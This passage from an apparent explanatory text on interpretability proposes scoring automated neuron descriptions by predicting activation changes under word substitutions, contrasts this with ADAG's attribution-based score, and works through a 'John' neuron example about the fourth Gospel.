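| "the" to "because" | Stays high | Predicts a fall | Makes no clear prediction | Predicts no change |

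The description based on the firing token fails in the first and last rows. "British place names", which ADAG might produce, identifies the right trigger but omits where the neuron fires. Only the last description gives the right answer in every row.

The score could be the correlation between predicted and actual changes in activation over many such pairs. A judge model would predict each change from the description alone, and the actual change would be measured by running the subject model on both texts. Unlike ADAG's score, this one wouldn't treat the credits as correct answers, so a description that repeated an error in RelP would score lower.

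The result would depend on which words researchers change. If they replaced only words with high credit, they would never test "near", whose influence RelP fails to detect. Some replacements should therefore be random, and some should involve several words at once, because changing one of thirty British spellings has little effect. Attribution can still help find promising candidates because it is fast. ADAG traced the circuits for 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four graphics cards.

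The "John" neuron would be a good first case. One could take a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel and replace "fourth" with "second", since the second Gospel is traditionally attributed to Mark. If the neuron's activation then moves close to zero, "fourth" is a trigger. If the activation hardly changes, the neuron may be responding to the Gospels in general, and a description such as "adds 'John' in questions about the fourth Gospel" would be too narrow.
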